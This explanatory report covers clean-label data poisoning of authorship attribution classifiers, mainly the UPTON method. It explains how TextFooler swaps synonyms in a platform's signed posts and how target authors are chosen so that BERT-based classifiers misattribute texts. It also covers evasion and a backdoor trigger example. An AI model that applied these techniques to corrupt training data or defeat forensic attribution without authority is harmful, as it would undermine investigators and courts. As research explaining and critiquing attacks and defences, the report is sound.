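# Data Poisoning Attacks on Authorship Attribution Classifiers

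## What is an authorship attribution classifier, and what does it mean to poison one?

An authorship attribution classifier is a model that assigns a text to one author from a fixed list. It is trained on texts labeled with those authors' names. For example, a model trained on signed columns by ten journalists can assign an unsigned column to one of the ten. A data poisoning attack interferes with the training. In this example, an attacker alters the signed columns before the model's builder collects them, which causes the trained model to give wrong names for texts that nobody has altered.

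The main study of such an attack proposes it as a way to protect writers. *UPTON* (Wang, Le and Lee, preprint December 2022, revised and published October 2023) proposed that publishing platforms alter their writers' signed posts. A stranger who trains a classifier on those posts should then be unable to identify the same writers when they publish anonymously, as an activist or a whistle-blower might.

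### How a classifier recognises an author

*The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) credits Mosteller and Wallace with the first computational work on attribution. In 1963 they used the frequencies of function words to identify who wrote the Federalist Papers, pseudonymous essays in defence of the proposed American constitution. *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (Segarra, Eisen and Ribeiro, 2014) defines function words as those that express grammatical relationships without carrying lexical meaning of their own, such as "the", "of" and "that". It argues that their use tends to be specific to an author because they are independent of content. That independence is doubtful, since a study of two Greek newspaper writers, cited in the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Haining Wang, 2023, revised 2026), found that four of ten frequent function words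 varied significantly with the topic.

Classifiers also count character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, including spaces and punctuation. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) recommends a small n, such as 2 or 3, because longer runs capture too much of the subject matter. Short runs pick up spelling ("organisation" or "organization"), tense endings, emoticons and punctuation, but they also pick up topic-related stems such as "bio". Haining Wang reports a comparison of 39 kinds of measurement on the work of forty British columnists, in which runs of two and three characters were the most successful single family.

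Vocabulary helps identify an author mainly where the language offers a choice of words. "Great", "good" and "terrific" can express the same approval in a text on any subject, so a writer's habitual choice among them is informative. "Cat" is less informative because it has few substitutes. An attacker who poisons data by substituting words can also exploit synonyms, because swapping them changes the meaning little.

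Topic is often the strongest cue to authorship, though it has the least to do with style. If one contributor to a film site reviews only action films, a classifier can learn to identify her by mentions of car chases rather than by how she writes. It will look accurate until she writes about something else. This makes it harder to hide an author, because changes that preserve a text's meaning also preserve its topic. Haining Wang describes an experiment by Malik and Awan in which heavy rewriting with a language model cut attribution accuracy on blogs by 66.5 percentage points. The same rewriting made no significant difference on a set of Reuters stories, where each journalist covers a fixed beat.

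Authorship attribution classifiers are accurate enough to worry people who write anonymously. With 50 candidates and a few thousand words of reference text for each, models that use a few hundred hand-designed features exceed 90% accuracy. With 100,000 blog authors, one model ranked the correct author first about one time in five, compared with one in 100,000 for random guessing.

Authorship verification is a related task in which a model takes two texts and predicts whether one person wrote both. A verification model can answer "no", but an ordinary attribution classifier must always pick someone from its list, even when the true author is not on it.

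### Fine-tuning BERT

BERT, a transformer neural network, learns its own cues instead of starting from ones a researcher has chosen, as the methods above do. Google's researchers first trained it to fill in hidden words in a large body of general text. This pretraining taught it to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. To adapt BERT to attribution, a researcher adds a small layer that outputs one score per author and continues the training on signed texts. This second stage, called fine-tuning, adjusts the new layer and usually the pretrained network beneath it until the right author tends to get the highest score.

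Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton (2022), in *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification*, describe a simple version of this method. Because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or word pieces) at a time, they split longer test texts into chunks of that length, use the classifier to predict an author for each chunk, and take the majority vote. The approach also works in other languages. Avram (2023), in *BERT-based Authorship Attribution on the Romanian Dataset called ROST*, used a BERT model pretrained on Romanian and reached a macro-accuracy (the average of the per-author accuracies) above 87% in some runs. *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis* (2026) describes attribution with BERT as widespread.

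Although BERT is widespread, Tyo and colleagues got better results on five of seven datasets from an older kind of model, built on character n-grams and similar counts. The averages were 76.50% for the older model and 66.71% for BERT. BERT won on the two datasets with the most text per author, and their rough advice is to prefer n-grams below 50,000 words per author and BERT above 100,000. *Are You Robert or RoBERTa?* (2022) reports the opposite on blog posts, where BERT reached an F1 score (a measure of correctness from 0 to 1) of 0.86 and the best of three classical classifiers reached 0.76. Those three were single off-the-shelf classifiers, while Tyo's was an ensemble with carefully built features, so both results may well be right. The disagreement matters because the poisoner in *UPTON* has to guess what kind of model the stranger will train.

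### Feature space and decision boundary

Suppose a classifier knows only two authors, Anna and Ben, and takes only two measurements from each text: the number of times "really" occurs per thousand words, and the number of semicolons. Each text is then a point on a graph, which is called the feature space. Anna seldom writes "really" and often uses semicolons, so her texts cluster around (1, 8). Ben's cluster around (8, 1). Training produces a line between the two clusters, called the decision boundary. Here it could be the diagonal where both counts are equal. An unsigned text at (2, 6) falls on Anna's side, so the classifier attributes it to her.

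In general the training data are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ stands for the measurements of text i and yᵢ for its author's name. The classifier f has adjustable settings θ, which in the example fix the position of the line and which name goes with which side. Training searches for the θ that minimises

Σ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ ),

a sum over all training texts in which the loss ℓ grows as the classifier's answer departs from the name on the text. Nothing in the formula checks whether xᵢ is what the author really wrote.

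Suppose someone edits the signed texts, adding "really"s to Anna's posts and removing semicolons from them until they land near (7, 2), and doing the reverse to Ben's. Each post keeps its author's name. The diagonal separates the clusters as neatly as before, but the names on either side are swapped, so the classifier attributes Anna's unaltered anonymous text at (2, 6) to Ben.

A swap this clean is a special case. With dozens of authors, Wang and colleagues aim for general confusion. They give texts under one name features that a classifier would otherwise associate with other names, so the pattern it learns fails on ordinary writing. BERT's feature space also has hundreds of dimensions, and none of them has to match a habit that a person could count. Changing a few words can move a text across a boundary in that space, while crossing the boundary on Anna and Ben's graph paper would take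 dozens of edits.

### Evasion, backdoors and poisoning

The oldest way to hide an author changes the unsigned text and leaves the training texts alone. In this kind of attack, called an evasion attack, the classifier is already built and θ stays fixed. Someone makes changes δ to the unsigned text x until f_θ(x + δ) gives a wrong name. When the purpose is privacy, researchers call this authorship obfuscation. *Keep It Private* (Bao and Carpuat, 2024) gives an example in which a comment about a film is rewritten, and "I'd not read this comment and go watch it" becomes "skip over this comment and go watch it". The new version gives the same advice without the slightly odd construction that might point to the writer.

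The games company Machine Zone sued an anonymous reviewer who had criticised it on the employment site Glassdoor, but failed to get the reviewer's identity. In *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, Haining Wang (2023) asks what would have happened if the company had analysed the prose. Wang used a public collection of writing by 17 authors, about 6,500 words each, to stand in for the staff. A simple classifier that counted function words ranked the true author of a withheld text first, with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a random guess. When Wang translated the text into German and back into English by machine, the true author dropped to third place. The translation took only a free program and changed a small part of the wording. This single example illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how well it works in general.

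Research on evasion goes back to about 2006, and language models have since made the rewriting far more thorough. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) rewrote celebrities' tweets with an open language model. This caused a verification model to fail to recognize that two texts had the same author in up to 92% of the pairs it had previously matched, though they did not test an attribution classifier. But someone has to alter every anonymous text before publishing it. Wang and colleagues add that some of these methods need access to the classifier's internals, or at least to its outputs for many trial queries, and that all of them leave the signed writing available for anyone to train on.

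A backdoor attack works at both stages. If someone inserts the meaningless string "qvx" into many of Ben's signed posts, the classifier learns to associate it with Ben. When Anna later puts "qvx" into an anonymous text, the classifier attributes the text to Ben. The string is called a trigger, and the classifier works normally without it. In subtler versions, the altered training texts share no words with the trigger, but some trigger must still appear in the test text. Wang and colleagues reject backdoors as a privacy tool because a platform cannot expect its writers to add trigger words to everything they publish anonymously elsewhere. Backdoors are also designed to keep accuracy high on ordinary texts, and Wang and colleagues want to destroy that accuracy.

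The remaining option is to poison only the training texts and lower accuracy everywhere. Anna's signed post "The vote was very close" becomes "The vote was really close", with similar small changes in the rest of the post and in her other posts, all of which keep her name. Her anonymous writing does not need to be changed. In the formula above, the changes enter through the xᵢ, so training produces a bad θ.

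### Who poisons whom

In most writing on data poisoning, the "attacker" is the party who tampers with the training data. Wang and colleagues call that party the "defender", because in their setting the tampering protects people, and they call the party who trains the classifier the "attacker". To avoid confusion, this report uses *poisoner* for the party who alters training texts to spoil the classifier, and *attributor* for the party who trains the classifier and uses it to name authors.

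The poisoner in *UPTON* is a publishing platform, or a company that works for one. It holds the original posts of all its writers and alters them before release. The attributor copies the released posts and the names on them, trains a classifier, and later applies it to anonymous texts from elsewhere. The poisoner does not know how the classifier is built, cannot query it, and never sees the anonymous texts.

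The platform therefore trains its own classifier on the clean posts, called the *surrogate classifier*, and uses it as a stand-in for the attributor's model to decide which changes will do damage. The plan works only if changes that mislead the surrogate also disturb the attributor's model. Wang and colleagues justify the plan by assuming that both parties use state-of-the-art transformers. But an attributor who had only a modest amount of text per author and followed the advice of Tyo and colleagues would choose n-grams instead.

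The poisoner may change only the words of a post, not the name on it, because writers would not accept a platform that credited their articles to other people. Researchers call an attack that leaves the labels correct *clean-label poisoning*. This constraint rules out shuffling the labels, the easiest way to ruin a classifier.

In exchange, the platform can alter many authors' posts in a coordinated way and so disturb the boundaries between all of them, whereas a single writer can disguise only her own posts. The extent of the platform's control depends on timing. The publisher of a finished collection can poison all of it before release, while a news site has to poison each new batch as it comes in. The least favourable case for the platform is when the attributor has already trained a good classifier on clean posts.

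The platform also controls only the text that passes through it. In the Machine Zone scenario, the employer would have trained its classifier on staff memoranda and e-mails from its own computers, which no publisher could have altered. The scheme may also not work against someone who asks a language model to compare the texts without training a classifier.

Poisoning can also hamper legitimate uses of attribution. Investigators use the same kind of classifier to analyse evidence for the courts, and social media companies use related tools to detect hijacked accounts. *StegoStylo* (Dilworth, 2026) adds copyright and plagiarism inquiries and the tracing of disinformation. Anyone who controls a body of signed text could spoil it for these purposes, and a platform that poisons its archive to protect whistle-blowers also protects harassers. Haining Wang, writing about test-time defences, considers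 such worries real but easy to overstate, since much attribution research serves forensic ends and can counterbalance the work on anonymity. This argument is weaker for poisoning, because obfuscation conceals one text at a time, while a poisoned archive degrades the reference material for every later investigation, including inquiries into writers who never asked for protection. An investigator with a court order might obtain the originals from the platform, if it has kept them.

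## How is a training text altered?

The platform first trains its surrogate classifier on the clean posts. In the 2023 version of *UPTON*, Wang and colleagues use an uncased BERT, which ignores capitalization. The surrogate stays fixed after training. For each text the platform submits, the surrogate returns one probability per author, and the platform uses these probabilities to guide its edits.

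The platform then alters the posts one at a time. It ranks the words of a post by how much each one contributes to the surrogate's prediction, then, starting from the top, replaces words with synonyms that push the prediction away from the true author. It rejects synonyms that are a different part of speech or that change the meaning of the sentence too much, and it skips very common words such as "the". Once the surrogate makes the intended wrong prediction, the platform stops replacing words and publishes the altered post under its real author's name.

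### The objective

Wang and colleagues write the goal of these edits in two forms. Let x be the original post, y its true author and δ the changes to the wording, so that x + δ is the altered post. f_θ is the surrogate, with its settings θ now fixed, and ℓ is the loss. In *non-target poisoning*, any wrong author will do, and the platform looks for changes that

maximise ℓ( f_θ(x + δ), y ).

In the second form, the platform first picks a particular wrong author t, called the *target author*, and looks for changes that

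minimise ℓ( f_θ(x + δ), t ).

A classifier's loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to a given author. If edits lower the surrogate's probability for the true author from 0.80 to 0.10, the loss on that author rises from 0.22 to 2.30. In both forms, x + δ must also keep roughly the same meaning as x.

The procedure stops as soon as the surrogate ranks a wrong author first (or, in the second form, ranks t first), so "maximise" and "minimise" are too strong. A post that only just crosses the decision boundary counts as a success.

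The platform wants the classifier that the attributor has yet to train to have a high loss on unaltered texts. Neither formula expresses this aim directly. Optimizing for it would require training a new classifier for every combination of edits under consideration, which is impractical. The two formulas require less computation, but they work as a substitute only if the damage carries over from the surrogate to the attributor's classifier.

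### TextFooler

A program called TextFooler chooses the words. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* to test how easily small changes of wording could fool classifiers of film reviews, news stories and similar texts. They used it for evasion, whereas Wang and colleagues use it against the surrogate and put the altered texts into the training set.

TextFooler needs only the classifier's probabilities. To measure the importance of a word, it deletes the word and checks how far the probability of the true label falls. For authorship, the importance of word i is

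Iᵢ = p_y(x) − p_y(x without word i),

where p_y is the surrogate's probability for the true author. If the deletion is enough to change the prediction to some other author z, TextFooler adds the amount by which the probability of z rose. A word that tips the result by itself therefore ranks especially high.

Much of TextFooler's effect comes from the ranking it uses to choose words. With the ranking, it cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. On news stories, accuracy was 12.5% with the ranking and 80.8% with random choice.

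TextFooler then removes stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "when", from the ranking. Jin and colleagues exclude them because replacing them tends to break the grammar. This is a serious limitation for authorship attribution. Stop words are largely the same as function words, and TextFooler replaces one word with one word, so function word frequencies barely change. Punctuation and sentence length also stay the same. A classifier that relied only on these features would learn almost the same thing from the altered posts as from the originals.

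TextFooler goes through the remaining words from most to least important and collects up to 50 candidate synonyms for each. It finds them using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that other researchers had adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. A candidate must have a cosine similarity to the original word above 0.7 (1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction) and be the same part of speech. TextFooler then puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the result with the earlier wording using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector meant to represent its meaning. It discards candidates whose similarity score is below a threshold ε.

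For this last comparison, Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler checks the new wording against the original text, but their printed algorithm checks it against the text as altered so far, which would allow many small shifts in meaning to add up. The setting of ε also matters, and Wang and colleagues do not report theirs in either version of *UPTON*. For the 2022 preprint they used OpenAttack, a public toolkit that includes TextFooler. According to OpenAttack's *Attackers API*, the default threshold is 0.5, with a comparison window of 15.

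If any surviving candidate changes the classifier's prediction, TextFooler picks the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise it picks the candidate that most lowers the true label's probability, keeps that change if it is an improvement, and moves on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues' original TextFooler accepts any wrong label, which suits non-target poisoning. Aiming it at a particular author takes little extra work. *TextAttack* (2020), which describes a toolkit for such attacks, divides them into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of transforming the text and a search method. Only the goal has to change here. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) likewise write in *OpenAttack* that most attacks can be aimed at a chosen label with a minor adjustment. The modified program gives priority to synonyms that raise the target author's probability and stops only when that author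 ranks first.

### An invented example

Suppose a platform has three writers, Anna, Ben and Carla, and wants one of Anna's sentences to resemble Ben's writing. The sentence and all the probabilities here are made up:

"The senator gave a shocking answer to a simple question."

The surrogate gives Anna a probability of 0.80. Removing "shocking" lowers her probability to 0.55, so the importance of that word is 0.25. Removing "answer" lowers it to 0.68, so its importance is 0.12. "Simple", "question", "gave" and "senator" have lower importance, and "the", "a" and "to" are stop words.

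The program therefore starts with "shocking", which it could replace with "shock", "appalling" or "startling". It rejects "shock" because that is usually a noun. "Appalling" would lower Anna's score to 0.50 and raise Ben's to 0.25, while "startling" would give Anna 0.52 and Ben 0.38. The program chooses "startling" because Ben is the target and this word raises his score more. Anna still scores highest, so the program moves on to "answer". It rejects "solution" because it changes the meaning too much, but accepts "reply", which puts Ben ahead.

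| Wording | Anna | Ben | Carla | Loss on Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a shocking answer" | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 2.12 |
| "a startling answer" | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| "a startling reply" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

The program has met its condition, so it stops swapping words, although more swaps might further reduce the loss on Ben. The platform publishes "The senator gave a startling reply to a simple question" under Anna's name.

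Without a target, the program would have chosen "appalling" at the first step, since that word lowers Anna's probability the most. The sentence would then have contained "a appalling", because "a" is a stop word, which the program never corrects.

### The quality of the substitutions

Errors of this kind are common enough that Jin and colleagues list several. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other" because it picked a synonym for the wrong sense of "show". It also replaced "biking" with "motorcycle". The check on sentence meaning prevents worse errors. In a film review, TextFooler changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot" with the check and to "melrose mise" without it.

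People found most of the altered sentences acceptable. Jin and colleagues asked native English speakers to rate the grammar of film-review sentences from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 4.22 and the altered versions 4.01. The altered sentences also scored 0.91 for keeping the original meaning, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar). But these sentences came from a set that averaged 20 words each. A columnist might accept one odd word in a sentence but object to fifty in an article published under her name.

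Some programs make fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler. Zeng and colleagues compared 15 attacks on a BERT model that classified short film reviews, and TextFooler had the highest success rate, 90%. An automatic checker counted 4.6 grammatical errors in TextFooler's output, compared with 2.9 for PWWS, another synonym-swapping program, which succeeded 78% of the time. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports a grammatical error rate at least 30% lower than TextFooler's. A platform trying to preserve the quality of its writers' prose would have reason to try one of these instead.

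Jin and colleagues also used a method that closely resembles clean-label poisoning, but for the opposite purpose. They added altered texts with correct labels to the original training texts and retrained BERT. The new model was harder to fool, and its accuracy under attack on film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. This result is compatible with *UPTON*, because Jin and colleagues measured resistance to TextFooler rather than accuracy on ordinary texts, and they kept the originals in the training set, which the platform in *UPTON* withholds. It suggests that altered texts can help a classifier that also learns from clean ones.

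### When no substitution succeeds

Sometimes TextFooler reaches the end of its list without changing the prediction. It then discards the partial edits and returns nothing. In Jin and colleagues' tests on five sets of texts, BERT still labelled between 6.6% and 19.3% of texts correctly after the attack.

A platform might fail more often than that. Jin and colleagues attacked texts that were new to the classifier, while the platform attacks the posts it used to train the surrogate, and classifiers tend to be more confident about their own training texts. It is also harder to get a text attributed to one particular author than to any wrong author. The difficulty may also depend on who wrote the text and which author is the target. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label a real news article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake one as real.

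In both versions of *UPTON*, Wang and colleagues make up to two attempts to reach a target author. If both fail, they switch to non-target poisoning and accept any wrong author. If that fails too, they release the post unchanged.

Wang and colleagues' 2022 preprint and 2023 version differ in how they retry a post when the first attempt fails. In *class-wide poisoning*, all posts by one author share a target author, chosen because the surrogate easily confuses the two. The preprint retries a failed class-wide post with the second-closest author as the target, while the 2023 version repeats the first setting. The older rule seems more sensible for class-wide posts, because TextFooler is deterministic and running it again on the same post with the same target should fail in the same way. Repeating the setting is more useful when each post has its own randomly drawn target, if the repeat includes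 a new draw.

Under these rules, some posts can remain unaltered even if the platform tries to poison every one. These are probably the posts in which the author's habits or usual topics are easiest for the surrogate to detect, so the attributor may receive clean copies of the most revealing texts.

### Computing cost and delay

Every deletion and every candidate synonym requires another prediction from the surrogate. Jin and colleagues counted these queries for BERT:

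| Texts | Average length in words | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 166 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 1,134 |
| News articles | 885 | 4,403 |

The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Zeng and colleagues timed TextFooler at 5.75 seconds per short review, with about 130 queries each. At the same speed per query, an 885-word article would take a little over three minutes, and an archive of 10,000 such articles about 22 days. These rough estimates are probably low, because BERT takes longer per query on longer texts. Failed attempts add to the total, since TextFooler goes through the whole list of words before giving up, and the platform may then start again twice.

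Wang and colleagues concede that generating the altered texts takes time and delays posting. They suggest running the work in parallel, which is feasible because the surrogate is fixed and each post can be altered independently. Zeng and colleagues cut the time per review to 3.25 seconds by using two processes instead of one. A delay of a few minutes hardly matters for an opinion column, but it would matter more on a site where people expect their comments to appear at once.

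The platform could also save some queries by using its own surrogate's gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to each part of the input. Jin and colleagues designed TextFooler for attackers who cannot see inside the model, and they note that finding the important words is trivial for those who can. For the news articles, using gradients would remove roughly a fifth of the queries. *ALISON*, a method for disguising the authorship of individual texts, needs no signals from the target classifier while it rewrites, and it is reportedly more than ten times as fast as earlier methods. But it was designed for evasion, and edits that hide the author of one text may not degrade a classifier trained on many.

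The surrogate can only choose among the authors in its training data, so when someone joins the site, the platform has to collect some of her writing and retrain the surrogate before it can alter her posts in this way. If the platform publishes her first posts before then, they appear unaltered.

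## Which author should an altered text be made to resemble?

TextFooler can push a post towards any author on the surrogate's list, so the platform needs a rule for choosing one. Wang and colleagues compare three rules, which differ in the condition that stops the editing. Here f(x) is the author the surrogate ranks first for text x. As before, yᵢ is the true author of text i and δᵢ is the edits to it.

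| Strategy | Editing stops when | Wrong author |
|---|---|---|
| Non-target | f(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ yᵢ | anyone |
| Sample-wide | f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = tᵢ | tᵢ, a random draw for each text from the authors other than yᵢ |
| Class-wide | f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = g(yᵢ) | g(yᵢ), the same for all texts by one author, never the author herself |

Under the non-target rule, the attacker alters a post just enough to move it across the nearest boundary of its author's region in the feature space. Suppose a platform has four writers, Anna, Ben, Carla and Dan, and Anna's region borders Ben's and Carla's but is far from Dan's. Her altered posts then land just inside Ben's or Carla's region and almost never in Dan's. Neighbouring authors' regions start to overlap, but most of the feature space stays the same. The edits are small, and Wang and colleagues expect the loss of accuracy to be small too.

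Sample-wide poisoning scatters Anna's posts over all three other regions, including Dan's, so that distant authors overlap as well. But it is difficult to move posts into distant regions. In the 2022 preprint, Wang and colleagues timed the three strategies on 1,000 texts from IMDb10, a set of film reviews by ten prolific IMDb contributors.

| Strategy (2022 preprint) | Seconds per text | Success within two attempts | Success after the non-target fallback |
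|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wide | 16.97 | 91.57% | 99.72% |
| Sample-wide | 38.35 | 43.71% | 99.22% |
| Non-target | 11.24 | 98.52% | 99.79% |

More than half of the texts in the sample-wide row missed their random targets and fell back to whichever wrong author was easiest to reach. This affects any comparison between the strategies, because a training set described as sample-wide is mostly a non-target one. Nobody has measured what sample-wide poisoning would do if every text reached its target.

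Class-wide poisoning tries to move everything Anna has written into one other author's region. The target has to be easy to reach, but it need not be the easiest for every post. The preprint shows all three altered versions of one film review of about 60 words. Without a target, one tiny edit was enough for the surrogate to classify the review as author 6's. The class-wide target was author 3, which the program reached by changing "very" to "really". The sample-wide target, drawn at random, was author 4, and reaching it took eight substitutions.

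### Choosing the target for class-wide poisoning

In the 2023 version, the platform finds the targets with a trial run. For each author, it

1. draws 100 of her texts at random,
2. alters each of them without a target until the surrogate names someone else,
3. counts the wrong names and takes the most frequent one as her target, and
4. alters all her texts until the surrogate ranks that target first.

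If 44 of Anna's 100 posts end up attributed to Ben, 33 to Carla and 23 to Dan, her target is Ben because he has the largest share, even though it is less than half. With 62 authors, the largest share could be much lower.

In the 2022 preprint, the platform instead tries targeted attacks between pairs of authors and gives each author the target with the highest success rate. The two rules can lead to different targets. Suppose Anna has written 100 posts. Ben is the nearest wrong author for 40 of them, but the attack can't get the other 60 attributed to him. Dan is nearest for 35. Carla is nearest for only 25, but the attack can get all 100 attributed to her. The 2023 rule would select Ben, and the attack would fail on 60 posts, whereas it would succeed on all 100 with Carla, the target under the 2022 rule.

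The newer rule requires much less computation, which may be the reason for the change. With 62 authors there are 62 × 61 = 3,782 ordered pairs, so testing each pair on 100 texts would take 378,200 targeted alterations. The 2023 rule requires 6,200 untargeted alterations, which would take about 19 hours on a single process at the preprint's 11.24 seconds each.

One of the four datasets is too small for the procedure as written. WJO consists of opinion articles by ten writers for *The Western Journal*, an American news site. Its training set has 600 texts, an average of 60 per author, but the algorithm draws 100 per author. The platform would have to use all of an author's texts or draw some more than once, and either way it would get less information than 100 different texts provide. If 60 texts split 31 to 29 between two candidates, changing two of them could reverse the choice. The other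 three training sets each average at least about 300 texts per author, according to the preprint's totals.

### A closed cycle of targets

Class-wide poisoning works best when the targets form a cycle. Let Anna's target be Ben, Ben's Carla, Carla's Dan and Dan's Anna. Suppose too that the poisoning is perfect, so that each altered post looks exactly like the target's writing and retains nothing of its real author. The attributor then trains on this collection:

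| Name on the training posts | Whose writing they resemble | Resulting error on clean texts |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Ben's | Ben's texts go to Anna |
| Ben | Carla's | Carla's texts go to Ben |
| Carla | Dan's | Dan's texts go to Carla |
| Dan | Anna's | Anna's texts go to Dan |

The classifier attributes Anna's anonymous text to Dan, although her own signed posts imitated Ben. Dan's signed posts imitated Anna, so the classifier learned to associate her style with his name. In general, it attributes a clean text by y to the author whose target was y, which is g⁻¹(y). Accuracy is therefore zero, compared with 25% for random guessing among four authors.

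Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, observed this reversal in photographs. They altered the pixels of training images slightly so that a fixed network misclassified them, kept the true labels, and trained new networks on the result. If the alterations made the fixed network classify dogs as cats, a new network classified clean photographs of cats as dogs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new networks labelled over 99.9% of the altered training images correctly. On the same images in their original form, the ResNet-18 network was right only 6.16% of the time, below the 10% expected from guessing.

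Fowl and colleagues assigned each class a different class as its target, with no two classes sharing a target. They numbered the classes and shifted each by three places, so class 0 went to class 3, class 3 to class 6 and so on, wrapping around at the end. With ten classes, this makes a single cycle through all ten. They did not choose targets for being close or easy to reach. Their method could reach a distant class because it can adjust every pixel of an image, while TextFooler has only a limited supply of synonyms.

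### Targets that do not form a cycle

In Wang and colleagues' preprint, class-wide poisoning moves one author's altered texts into another's old region, while someone else's texts move into the region she has left. The 2023 version uses the term "circle of defense". But choosing each author's target separately, as the most frequent wrong answer for her texts, doesn't guarantee that anyone else's texts will move into her old region.

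Suppose a single measurement separates the four writers, with Dan at 0, Carla at 5, Anna at 8 and Ben at 10. If each takes the nearest neighbour as a target, Anna's is Ben, Ben's is Anna, Carla's is Anna and Dan's is Carla. The perfectly poisoned collection then looks like this:

| Name on the training posts | Whose writing they resemble |
|---|---|
| Anna | Ben's |
| Ben | Anna's |
| Carla | Anna's |
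| Dan | Carla's |

The classifier will attribute Ben's clean texts to Anna and Carla's to Dan. Anna's style appears under both Ben's and Carla's names, so the classifier will divide her clean texts between them in some way. Nothing in the collection resembles Dan's writing, so training gives the classifier no reason to attribute his clean texts to any particular wrong author, though it still has to choose an author.

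If no other author's altered posts imitate Dan, the classifier may well still attribute his unaltered posts to him. Real alterations are imperfect, and the altered posts he signs keep his punctuation, function words and subjects. An experiment by Fowl and colleagues supports this. They altered images under a permutation of classes in which cats imitated frogs and frogs imitated trucks, and they relabelled each image with the class it imitated. They then deleted all the cat photographs, so no training image imitated a frog. A new network trained on the remaining images failed to recognise clean frogs and tended to call them trucks, which was the label on the altered frogs. Dan's altered posts are labelled "Dan", so the same tendency would lead a classifier to the correct author. The experiment involved only one class of images and changed the labels, so it is only suggestive, but it implies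 that an author whom nobody imitates gets the weakest protection on the platform.

The average accuracy could hide this. If the four wrote equally often and the classifier recognised all of Dan's texts but none of the others', its accuracy would be 25%. That equals the chance level, so the platform would appear to have succeeded completely even though Dan was still identified every time.

A cycle of all four authors could not even arise from nearest neighbours if distance were the same in both directions. For Ben to prefer Carla to Anna, Carla must be closer to him than Anna is. Following the cycle round in this way, with d for distance and initials for the authors, gives

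d(A,B) > d(B,C) > d(C,D) > d(D,A) > d(A,B),

which is impossible. Barring ties, the only closed loops are pairs of authors who are each other's nearest neighbours, and every other author belongs to a chain leading into such a pair. The difficulty of altering a text can depend on the direction, as with the real and fake news articles in the previous section, so longer cycles remain possible in practice. The algorithm does nothing to produce them.

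With many authors, there could be many gaps. If each of 62 authors were assigned a random target, about 23 on average would be nobody's target. The actual choices are not random, so the true number could be higher or lower, and texts that miss their targets may land in some of the gaps.

Several authors sharing one target causes a second problem. In the example, a resemblance to Anna no longer distinguishes posts labelled Ben from posts labelled Carla, so the classifier has to rely on the habits the platform failed to remove. Fowl and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their results on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Clean training gave an accuracy of 66.56%. Untargeted alterations reduced it to 36.63%, while the permutation reduced it to 1.45%. They found that untargeted alterations can push images into a relatively small number of classes, and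 suggest that a network ignores such features because they don't help distinguish the labels. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the two methods did about equally well, with accuracies of 6.25% for untargeted alterations and 7.25% for the permutation. Wang and colleagues' 2023 rule falls between these methods because it fixes one target per author but derives the targets from untargeted attacks.

A platform could avoid both problems by assigning each author a different target. It already has an estimate of how easily each author's texts can be made to resemble those of every other author, and standard methods can find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total success rate. Some writers would then get a more distant target, so altering their posts would take more substitutions or fail more often. Wang and colleagues do not test this alternative.

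### Shift and dispersion in the feature space

The preprint also measures where the altered texts go. For each text, Wang and colleagues took the list of 768 numbers that the surrogate BERT computes just before it scores the authors. They then calculated two quantities for one author in each dataset:

shift = ‖ mean of altered texts − mean of original texts ‖

dispersion = average of ‖ altered text − mean of altered texts ‖

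The double bars stand for straight-line distance in 768 dimensions. A large shift means the author's texts as a group have moved far from where they were, and a large dispersion means they have spread out. The table gives the shift first and the dispersion second. IMDb62 consists of reviews by 62 IMDb contributors, and Enron consists of e-mails by 100 Enron employees.

| Strategy (2022 preprint) | IMDb10 | IMDb62 | Enron | WJO |
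|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-target | 10.36 / 10.94 | 16.03 / 7.95 | 12.92 / 9.78 | 19.78 / 12.67 |
| Sample-wide | 15.24 / 14.13 | 16.35 / 14.38 | 16.32 / 11.78 | 22.56 / 20.34 |
| Class-wide | 7.38 / 1.73 | 8.99 / 2.04 | 7.02 / 1.94 | 16.07 / 8.67 |

Class-wide poisoning moves an author's texts the least and keeps them closest together, yet it lowers accuracy the most in the preprint's tests. This counts against one of the preprint's explanations, that greater dispersion makes authors overlap more and so makes them harder to classify. By that reasoning, sample-wide poisoning should lower accuracy the most.

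Consistency explains the results better. After class-wide poisoning, nearly all the posts signed by Anna have the same borrowed features, and a classifier can reach a low training loss by learning the simple rule that those features indicate Anna. That rule fails on Ben's real writing. After sample-wide poisoning, a resemblance to Ben appears under every name except Ben's, so it is little help in identifying who signed a post. The classifier does better by relying on the habits that Anna's posts still share after the synonym changes, and those habits also appear in her anonymous texts.

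If the alterations were perfect, sample-wide poisoning would also bring accuracy to zero, because Ben's region would contain posts signed by Anna, Carla and Dan but none signed by Ben. The preprint's classifiers remained far more accurate than that. Two likely reasons are that the altered texts kept some of their writers' habits and that many missed their random targets.

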